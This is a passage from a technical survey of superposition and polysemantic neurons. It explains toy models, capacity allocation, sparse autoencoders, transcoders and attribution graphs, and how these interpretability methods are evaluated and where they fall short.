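(1 + I) × p² / 6 if the two features share

For two equally important features that are each active 10% of the time, dropping one adds 0.033 to the model's loss, while letting them share adds only 0.0033. If the second feature has an importance of 0.1, sharing is better only when each feature is active less than about 18% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found a sharp switch between dropping a feature and sharing, in line with their calculations.

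Without the ReLU, the readout of −0.8 would remain as an error. A version of the model without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast for two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, while even the best linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

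### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained models to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. The chance that two or more of the five features are active at once is 26% at 80% sparsity and 8% at 90%.

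In the pentagon, feature 1 lies on the horizontal axis, each following feature is 72 degrees further round, and every direction has length 1. When one feature is active with a value of 1, the readout for any other feature is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other two.

| Feature | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate | Readout with only feature 1 active | Readout with features 1 and 3 active |
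|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the negative readouts but leaves false readouts of 0.31 for features 2 and 5. A bias of −0.31 removes those too, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can correct this. If each has a length of 1.20, all the readouts grow by a factor of 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then gives exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. This is why the directions in the trained pentagons did not have a length of 1. The correction is exact only when feature 1 has a value of 1. If the value is 0.5, the model outputs 0.28, and if it is below 0.31, the model outputs 0.

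If features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, each lowers the other's readout by 0.81, to 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so it has the strongest readout, 0.62, even though it is inactive. With the longer directions and the bias, the model outputs 0.45 for feature 2 and zero for everything else, so it misses both active features and produces a false one. Neighbouring features interfere with each other less. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the model detects both but overestimates them, at 1.45 each.

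In further toy models, Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together and others never. Features that occurred together tended to be at right angles, or close together if there was no room for that. Those that never did tended to interfere with each other, often by pointing in opposite directions. If real networks behave similarly, this would help explain why the things sharing a neuron look unrelated. Few photographs show both lipstick and a wild boar, so a neuron that responds to both will rarely cause an error.

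Suppose a researcher could record only the horizontal coordinate of the pentagon. This coordinate is highest for feature 1, rises slightly for features 2 and 5, and falls for features 3 and 4. The vertical coordinate rises for features 2 and 3 and falls for features 4 and 5. Each coordinate looks polysemantic when read alone, even though every feature has its own direction and the model can identify any one of them from both coordinates.

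This model has no privileged basis because no nonlinearity acts on h. To make the hidden numbers more like real neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to each one. Features then lined up with individual neurons much more often. When features were common, many neurons stored just one feature, and as features became sparser, more neurons stored several. Some models contained both kinds of neuron.

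Another experiment in the paper trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. An absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so without sharing, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the model represented more features than it had neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so a list of top examples would make it look monosemantic.

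### Which features have to share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat superposition as a way of dividing up a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum covers all features, including i itself. The capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with feature i, and 0 if the model doesn't store the feature at all. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, so the five together use up both dimensions.

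Scherlis and colleagues calculated how a small model with too few neurons should divide its capacity among features to minimize its loss. The model has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if, even then, a little more capacity for it would reduce the loss by more than that amount. Features get no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

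Features whose importance is above a certain threshold get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and any in between share dimensions. The threshold is higher when neurons are scarcer. How many features share depends on their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for values that are usually near zero but occasionally large, as those of sparse features are. No features share if the kurtosis is 3 or less. At a kurtosis of 11, features share if their importance is between one-fifth of the threshold and the threshold.

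This is an account of which features share neurons under superposition, so it doesn't compete with superposition as an explanation. If it holds in a real model, we would expect the most important features to have their own neurons and many of the others to share.

### Why a large layer has room for so many directions

Five directions have to overlap a lot in two dimensions, but they don't have to in thousands of dimensions. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions is a sum of d terms, each about 1/d in size and as likely to be negative as positive. The terms mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 1/√d. That is 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.008 in 14,336 dimensions, the number of neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

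A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. By a standard bound, one can choose about e^(dε²/4) directions so that no two have a dot product larger than ε in size. For d = 14,336 and ε = 0.1, this comes to more than 10¹⁵ directions, with every pair within six degrees of a right angle.

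But a layer can't use all of those directions at once, because small overlaps add up. If k other features are fully active, their random overlaps add an error of about √(k/d) to a readout. In the Llama layer, 100 active features would cause an error of about 0.08, which a small bias could remove. With 5,000, the error would be about 0.6, so even a very wide layer needs sparse features.

The guarantees that Shi and colleagues review are stricter because they cover every combination of active features, not just typical ones. A single linear map can recover every combination only if the layer's width grows nearly as fast as the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimization can do this with a width roughly proportional to that number. But a neuron in the next layer only computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity, so it can't run sparse optimization in one step.

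### Other causes of mixed responses

A neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has no superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but each feature changes the activation of both neurons. To exclude such cases, Shi and colleagues count features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

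The distinction affects what researchers should do about mixed neurons. If the features are only rotated, rotating the axes back gives each feature its own unit. Under superposition, no rotation can do this, so researchers have to look for more directions than there are neurons, as they do with sparse autoencoders. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute the mixed ResNet-50 neurons to the freedom to choose different axes, though they acknowledge that a privileged basis limits this freedom. The limit may be weak for features that seldom occur together, since mixing them rarely causes errors.

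Sometimes a neuron has to combine features to do a calculation. For example, a network can multiply x and y by using the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The neurons that compute the two squares respond to both x and y, even though there are only two features to represent.

Chance can also put two features on one neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* showed, with theory and experiments, that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are plenty of neurons for all the features. Weights are random before training, so two features may have their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections. If 100 features each start on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron, even though some 900 neurons are free. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a proof that a constant fraction of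 such collisions can lead to polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. A collision is most likely to last if the two features rarely occur together, because features that often occur together cause errors that training can reduce by separating them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents chance as an additional cause that can operate alongside superposition.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports another explanation, proposed by Marshall and Kirchner, that noise during training causes neurons to respond to unrelated things. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons at each training step. A feature survives this better if several neurons carry it, but when many features are spread out this way, every neuron can end up carrying more than one.

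Researchers may also count inputs as unrelated when they share something simple, such as a word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied neurons that fire for a word such as "bank" whether it means a lender or the side of a river. They compared MLP activations on pairs of sentences in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the activations were more similar when two sentences used the same word with different meanings than when they used different words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same-word pairs and 0.076 for the same-meaning pairs.

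A neuron that responds to the word "bank" has one trigger, but the usual measures count the word's two meanings as evidence of superposition. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for this in GPT-2, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic no longer counted as such. They consider this a conservative estimate. Still, shared spelling can't explain why a neuron fires for both HTTP requests and Korean text. Nick Cammarata has since argued more broadly that the things a neuron responds to are often related, because during training it starts with one pattern and extends to related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization.

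### Evidence from real language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in seven models of the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one, to detect more than 100 features of the input.

Some of these features were compound words such as "social security", which means something different from its two parts. The probes had to tell "social security" apart from "social" followed by another word and from "security" preceded by another word. For each of 21 compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that did this almost perfectly. But when they ran the models on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors",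 but in a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Its top examples therefore show little of what else it responds to.

One of these neurons is not enough to identify "social security" in ordinary text, but several together are. When Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three neurons from one layer, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. To see why, suppose that each of the three has an activation of 2 on "social security", for a total of 6. Another phrase might give an activation of 4 on one neuron but nothing on the other two, for a total of 4.

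Compound words are well suited to this kind of sharing. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the features for two different phrases are never active at the same position. This matches the easy case of the pentagon, in which only one feature is active and a bias can remove the false readouts.

Two further results support superposition in the early layers. Toy models that store many features tend to have long weight vectors and negative biases, as the pentagon does. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination much more strongly in about the first quarter of the layers than in the rest, though this evidence is indirect because the combination could have other causes. They also found that single neurons predicted compound words better than random mixtures of neurons did. Like Bau and colleagues' rotation test, this is evidence against features that lie along arbitrary directions.

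The middle layers contained neurons that looked monosemantic, most clearly for broad properties of a text. One fired on French text, and another on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. Scherlis and colleagues' account would lead us to expect clean neurons for broad, useful properties. But Gurnee and colleagues stress that proving a neuron has only one meaning is extremely hard. Their French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and a sufficiently rare second meaning might never appear in a sample.

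These results don't conclusively show superposition, which Gurnee and colleagues say would require identifying more features than neurons. They tested for little more than 100 features, and their largest model has about 524,000 neurons. They argue that language contains far more useful features than any of these models has neurons. GPT-3, for instance, probably has information about more people than it has neurons, of which there are roughly five million. This is a good reason to expect some features to share neurons, but it doesn't establish how many features a model actually represents.

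A feature can also involve several neurons because it combines simpler features. For example, a model could recognize a living female soccer player from one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe would then need three neurons even though each has a single clear meaning. This explanation seems less likely for "social security", because each of the three neurons that respond to that phrase also fires for many unrelated phrases. But all seven models come from one family and are very small by current standards, so it is uncertain how common this arrangement is in the largest models.

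### What toy models can't establish

Toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and under what conditions. The main condition is that features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active, and language seems to meet it. Elhage and colleagues note that a model may have learned features for people whose names appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, which makes those features extremely sparse.

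Toy models can't show how many of the mixed neurons in a large model are due to superposition. In a toy model, the researchers decide in advance what the features are, how often each occurs and how much it matters. Nobody has such a list for a large model, and its features are unlikely to be independent of each other. Two features on one neuron in a toy model are unrelated because the researchers made them so, whereas in a real model people judge whether they are unrelated by looking at examples. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and both kinds of neuron to exist in real networks too, but they are much less confident that the pentagons and other regular shapes do.

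Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, ran into this problem when they compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In pairs of toy models, they could see that both models stored many of the same features but distributed them differently over the neurons. The features of image classifiers are unknown, so they tested this indirectly by training ResNet-50 and a vision transformer twice each and measuring how well the units of the two copies matched. In three of the four layers they tested, features from sparse autoencoders matched better than the original units, but in the fourth, a middle layer of ResNet-50, they matched worse. The improvement is what we would expect from superposition, but it would also occur without superposition if each copy had stored the same features along differently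 rotated axes.

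## Replacing neurons with learned features

To separate features in superposition, researchers need to identify more directions than there are neurons and tell which few are active on a given input. They usually do both by training a second network on the activations of the first. They then label and study the second network's units instead of the original neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

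A sparse autoencoder receives a vector x of activations, such as the outputs of one layer's neurons at one token, and tries to reproduce it from a small number of active features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

L = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first line is the encoder. Each row of Wₑ is a direction, and multiplying the activations by it measures how far they point that way. The bias bₑ acts as a threshold, and ReLU sets anything below it to zero. The result, f, has one number per feature, and there are usually many more features than neurons. The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. The encoder subtracts the fixed offset b_d and the decoder adds it back.

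The autoencoder learns its features, which no one specifies in advance, by minimizing the loss in the third line. The first term of the loss measures how far the copy x′ is from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total activation of all the features.

The penalty pushes training toward features instead of arbitrary axes. In the pentagon from the previous section, feature 3 alone produces the point (−0.81, 0.59). A dictionary with one unit for each positive and negative direction along the two axes could reconstruct this point exactly, but it would need two active units with a total activation of 1.40. A unit that points along feature 3 needs an activation of only 1. The penalty is lowest when the dictionary contains all five original directions.

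Training could reduce the penalty without making f any sparser, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, so researchers fix the lengths at 1 or include them in the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present. If the correct activation is 1, (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 produces an activation of 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature activations on each input, a method called TopK.

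A single-layer encoder won't always find the best combination of features. Older methods run a separate search for each input, which takes far longer. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself can't access, since its next layer can't run such a search either.

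### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a language model with one attention block and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. Of these, they set aside 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired less than once in a million.

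One learned feature fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. No single neuron is nearly as specific to Arabic. Across the top 20 examples for every neuron, there was only one Arabic text, and the neuron that tracked the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, so anyone labelling neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed it. An autoencoder for a second model that differed only in its random starting weights contained a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

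To test whether the typical feature is this clear, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their highest activations. Jermyn gave high ratings when a specific description fitted both the examples and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

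That difference is large, but it comes from one rater, who had helped develop the method, and from only 162 features and neurons. An automated test gave a smaller gap in the same direction. Claude read a description of what made a unit fire, then judged which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

An autoencoder might also pick up patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the model's weights and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. The only features they could make much sense of fired on a single token. They also showed that removing the Arabic feature from the original model made its predictions of Arabic text worse. The autoencoder was trained without information about how later stages use the activations,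 so this effect is good evidence that the model itself uses the feature.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is a very easy case. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. But 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

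In an automated test, Templeton and colleagues found randomly chosen features significantly easier to interpret than neurons from the preceding MLP layer. Some features were also quite abstract. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers held this feature at three times its normal maximum while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they held it at a strongly negative value while the model read code with a bug, the model gave the output that the code would have had without the bug. Both the inputs that activate the feature and its effects on the model's output suggest that it represents errors in code.

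Another feature fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Greek, Russian and Japanese. When Templeton and colleagues held its activation at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" creates a false sense of security, because most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific and include other landmarks, but they argue that strong ones matter most for the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of the label as a guide to the feature's main effect, but it doesn't make the feature a reliable detector of the bridge.

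Automated descriptions of features have the same problems as neuron labels. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score even though the feature doesn't fire on many phrases that fit it. The researchers expect such errors to become more serious as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

Rare concepts may also require very large dictionaries. In a passage that *domain specific saes* quotes, Templeton and colleagues say that if a concept appears once in a billion training tokens, a dictionary may need about a billion working features before one of them stands for that concept alone. Finding every feature would take much more computing power than training the model did.

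### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the model computed them. To study the computation, researchers train a transcoder, which has the same kind of encoder and decoder but learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore has the same role as a neuron, reading from the residual stream and writing back to it, but there are many more features than neurons and only a few are active at a time.

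This makes it possible to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. Say that a feature s in layer 5 has an activation of 3, and that its output direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction that a feature t reads in layer 9. Then s adds 1.5 to the sum that activates t. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes this as

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. Information can also travel from s to t through attention, so w has to include those paths too. To calculate them, researchers fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used such contributions to work backwards. It starts from one feature, finds the earlier components that did most to activate it, and repeats the process for each of those.

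In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so later layers don't need their own copy of it. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph in which most nodes are active features and the links are their contributions to each other and to the answer. They removed the weakest nodes and links, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

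In one example, the researchers prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A shortcut also ran alongside this two-step path. Because the graph describes the transcoder and not Claude itself, the researchers tested it by changing the features in Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, though it doesn't confirm every link in the graph.

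The graphs also contained features that fire just before a word is likely and then make that word less likely, including one that does this for "Austin". These features resemble the depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found, so labeling a learned feature by its activations can mislead readers about its effect, as it can for a neuron.

By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Each graph includes error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real activations. These nodes make the reconstruction match the model exactly on the graph's prompt, but nobody can interpret them.

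Without the corrections, the match is much worse. Barez and colleagues report a test on an 18-layer model in which the transcoder's output completely replaced that of the MLP blocks, and the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, without showing why a token attended to one word and not another. Barez and colleagues describe efforts to simplify attention patterns by fine-tuning a model until each attention head attends to only a few tokens, which also makes the graphs smaller.

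Cross-layer transcoders are expensive because every layer needs a separate decoder for each later layer. Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

N = e × d² × (L² + 3L) / 2

where d is the width of the residual stream, L is the number of layers, and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. With the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B and e = 32, this comes to about 300 billion weights, nearly 40 times as many as the model has. Training a set of these transcoders for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B took roughly 3,844 hours of computation on H100 chips.

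Researchers have since extended the method to images. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates pictures by removing noise in steps. The same MLP block runs at every step, on an image with less and less noise, so the transcoder also takes the current step into account. Links between features have the same strength for all inputs if they pass only through MLP blocks. Other links pass through attention, which *DifFRACT* freezes separately for each prompt, so a graph still explains only how the network handled one prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adapts the method to models that take both images and text, and relies on human experts to turn each graph into a final circuit.

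### How much of the model the features miss

The simplest way to check whether a dictionary is complete is to put its reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations. The model's predictions get worse, and researchers often express the damage as a share of the loss recovered:

1 − (L_with − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Here L_original is the normal prediction error, L_with is the error with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the error when all activations are set to zero. On this measure, Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes, and their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

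Such scores can greatly overstate how good a reconstruction is. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. Its reconstruction scored 98.2%, but GPT-4's predictions using this reconstruction were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Both numbers can be right because setting the residual stream to zero makes the loss, L_zero, very high. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 12 when the activations are set to zero and to 2.2 with the reconstruction. The score is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. But language models improve very slowly with scale, so reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 might take ten times as much training compute. That is why Gao and colleagues consider the equivalent amount of training compute a more natural measure than the share of the loss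 recovered.

The 10% figure refers to training compute, not to the share of the model's features that the dictionary contains. A model trained with a tenth of the compute still gets grammar and common facts right, and its additional errors mostly involve rarer knowledge and harder inferences. If the same is true of the reconstruction, the features may explain routine predictions well while missing much of what makes the larger model more capable. The experiment also replaced activations at only one point. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires features in many layers, and their errors can add up.

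*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short period of extra training, in which the autoencoder learns to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, significantly narrows the gap in loss. However, Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

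A perfect reconstruction wouldn't be enough either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector. It would reproduce each vector exactly with one active feature but reveal nothing about how the model is organized. The original neurons also reproduce a layer's activations exactly, and Arora and colleagues later found that neurons can be about as sparse a basis as learned features.

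### Features that split, go missing or change between runs

Features also depend on the dictionary size researchers choose. When Bricken and colleagues increased theirs from 512 to 4,096 features, the number that responded to base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) rose from one to three. At 16,384 there were many more. In another dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, and they suspect that small dictionaries merge features that are separate in the model. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compared dictionaries for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to nearly 100,000 features. The larger ones contained some new features and finer versions of old ones. So researchers can't infer how many concepts a model has from the number of features in a dictionary.

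Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to fire on "short" because the dictionary has another feature for that word. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it grows with total activation. If the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each needs an activation of 1, using both gives a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them produces the same vector with an activation of 1.41. Training can therefore reduce the loss by building "starts with S" into the feature for "short". Someone who read only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the first letter of "short".

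Two dictionaries can also differ when only the random numbers used in training change. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur, although common and clear-cut ones tend to be stable. This may be why the Arabic feature had such a close match in a second model, while many rarer features would not. Because many features don't recur, researchers should hesitate to treat an unusual feature from a single training run as a component of the model.

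*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines two earlier sets of results into a theoretical argument that the method can find real features. The first shows that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of their data, but as linear mixtures. The second gives guarantees for separating such mixtures when the features are sparse. Barez and colleagues explain that these guarantees usually require directions that don't overlap much, but expect considerable overlap in large language models. The theory therefore gives a reason to think that features can be recovered, but it doesn't show that a particular dictionary has recovered them.

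### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary would still be useful if it were better than the alternatives at practical tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The first task was to detect the concept in new texts, including difficult ones that used a related word in another sense.

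The second task was steering, which means changing the model's internal activations so that its answers bring in the concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it brought in the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer that constantly mentions the concept but ignores the instruction gets no credit.

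Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. The best way to steer was to ask for the concept in the prompt, and fine-tuning came second. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. It finds a direction by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and it needed only 144 example texts per concept. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes also beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

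In these comparisons, the simple methods learned from labeled examples of the concept they had to detect, whereas the autoencoders had learned their features beforehand without labels. But the concepts in *AxBench* came from descriptions of the autoencoders' features, which should have helped the autoencoders. If those descriptions were wrong, as they often are for neurons, the benchmark may have tested features on concepts they didn't represent.

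Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found evidence for this explanation. When they used labelled data to select and label the autoencoder features, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a widely used form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. They call the work a partial rebuttal. It suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that had been poorly labelled, but using labelled data gives up some of the method's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need labelled examples.

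That advantage matters most when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Barez and colleagues recommend using supervised methods, such as probes, to study known concepts and sparse autoencoders to explore. Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders for exploration. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe them as valuable for studying transcripts of worrying model behavior, because the active features can reveal something researchers hadn't thought to test for, such as the model recognizing that it is being evaluated.

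Der and colleagues also say that the method is unwieldy, since even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. They tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. When Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct got a number puzzle wrong, the strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. However, averaging lost some detail, and the averaged features were worse for telling one turn apart from nine others, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features.

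### Training networks to be readable

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. Another option is to design the network so that it is easier to read in the first place. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2022 with SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. Barez and colleagues give the formula as

SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u)

where u lists the neurons' sums before the nonlinearity. The softmax raises e to the power of each sum and divides by the total, which gives every neuron a share between 0 and 1. In a layer of four neurons, sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0 become about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0. Sums of 2, 2, 2 and 2 form a vector of the same length, but they become 0.5 each. A feature on one neuron thus keeps most of its strength while one spread over several loses most of it.

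SoLU made more neurons interpretable. But the neurons it suppressed still carried mixtures of features at low activations, and a later normalization step could amplify these activations again. SoLU had therefore moved part of the superposition into low activations, where it was harder to see.

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. Training on next-token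 prediction therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. Sparse autoencoders are trained on squared error instead, which doesn't favor polysemantic neurons in the same way.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, introduced in November 2025, limit the connections between neurons instead of the activations. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually tightens the limit, in some cases until fewer than 1% of the weights remain. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others. Barez and colleagues report that the neurons are more monosemantic and that the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. Replacing components with their average values confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

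Making a network sparser makes it easier to read but less capable at a given size. A larger sparse network can recover some of the loss, because its circuits are smaller than those of a smaller network with equal performance. But sparse networks take substantially more compute to train than ordinary ones, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even a modest modern language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, so the method is still far from producing a readable version of one.

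## Are the things that share a neuron really unrelated?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and sparse networks because they believed that ordinary neurons mix unrelated things. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the belief was largely wrong. Cammarata accepts that several things can share a neuron but disagrees about why they do.

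Cammarata thinks the things that share a neuron are nearly always related, in ways that researchers had missed. Under superposition, as he understands it, many different groupings of features would work almost equally well, as long as the features rarely interfere with each other. Researchers would then learn very little from which features share a neuron, and they would have to separate the features before they could study anything. If Cammarata is right, they can study neurons directly instead of first training a second network to stand in for them.

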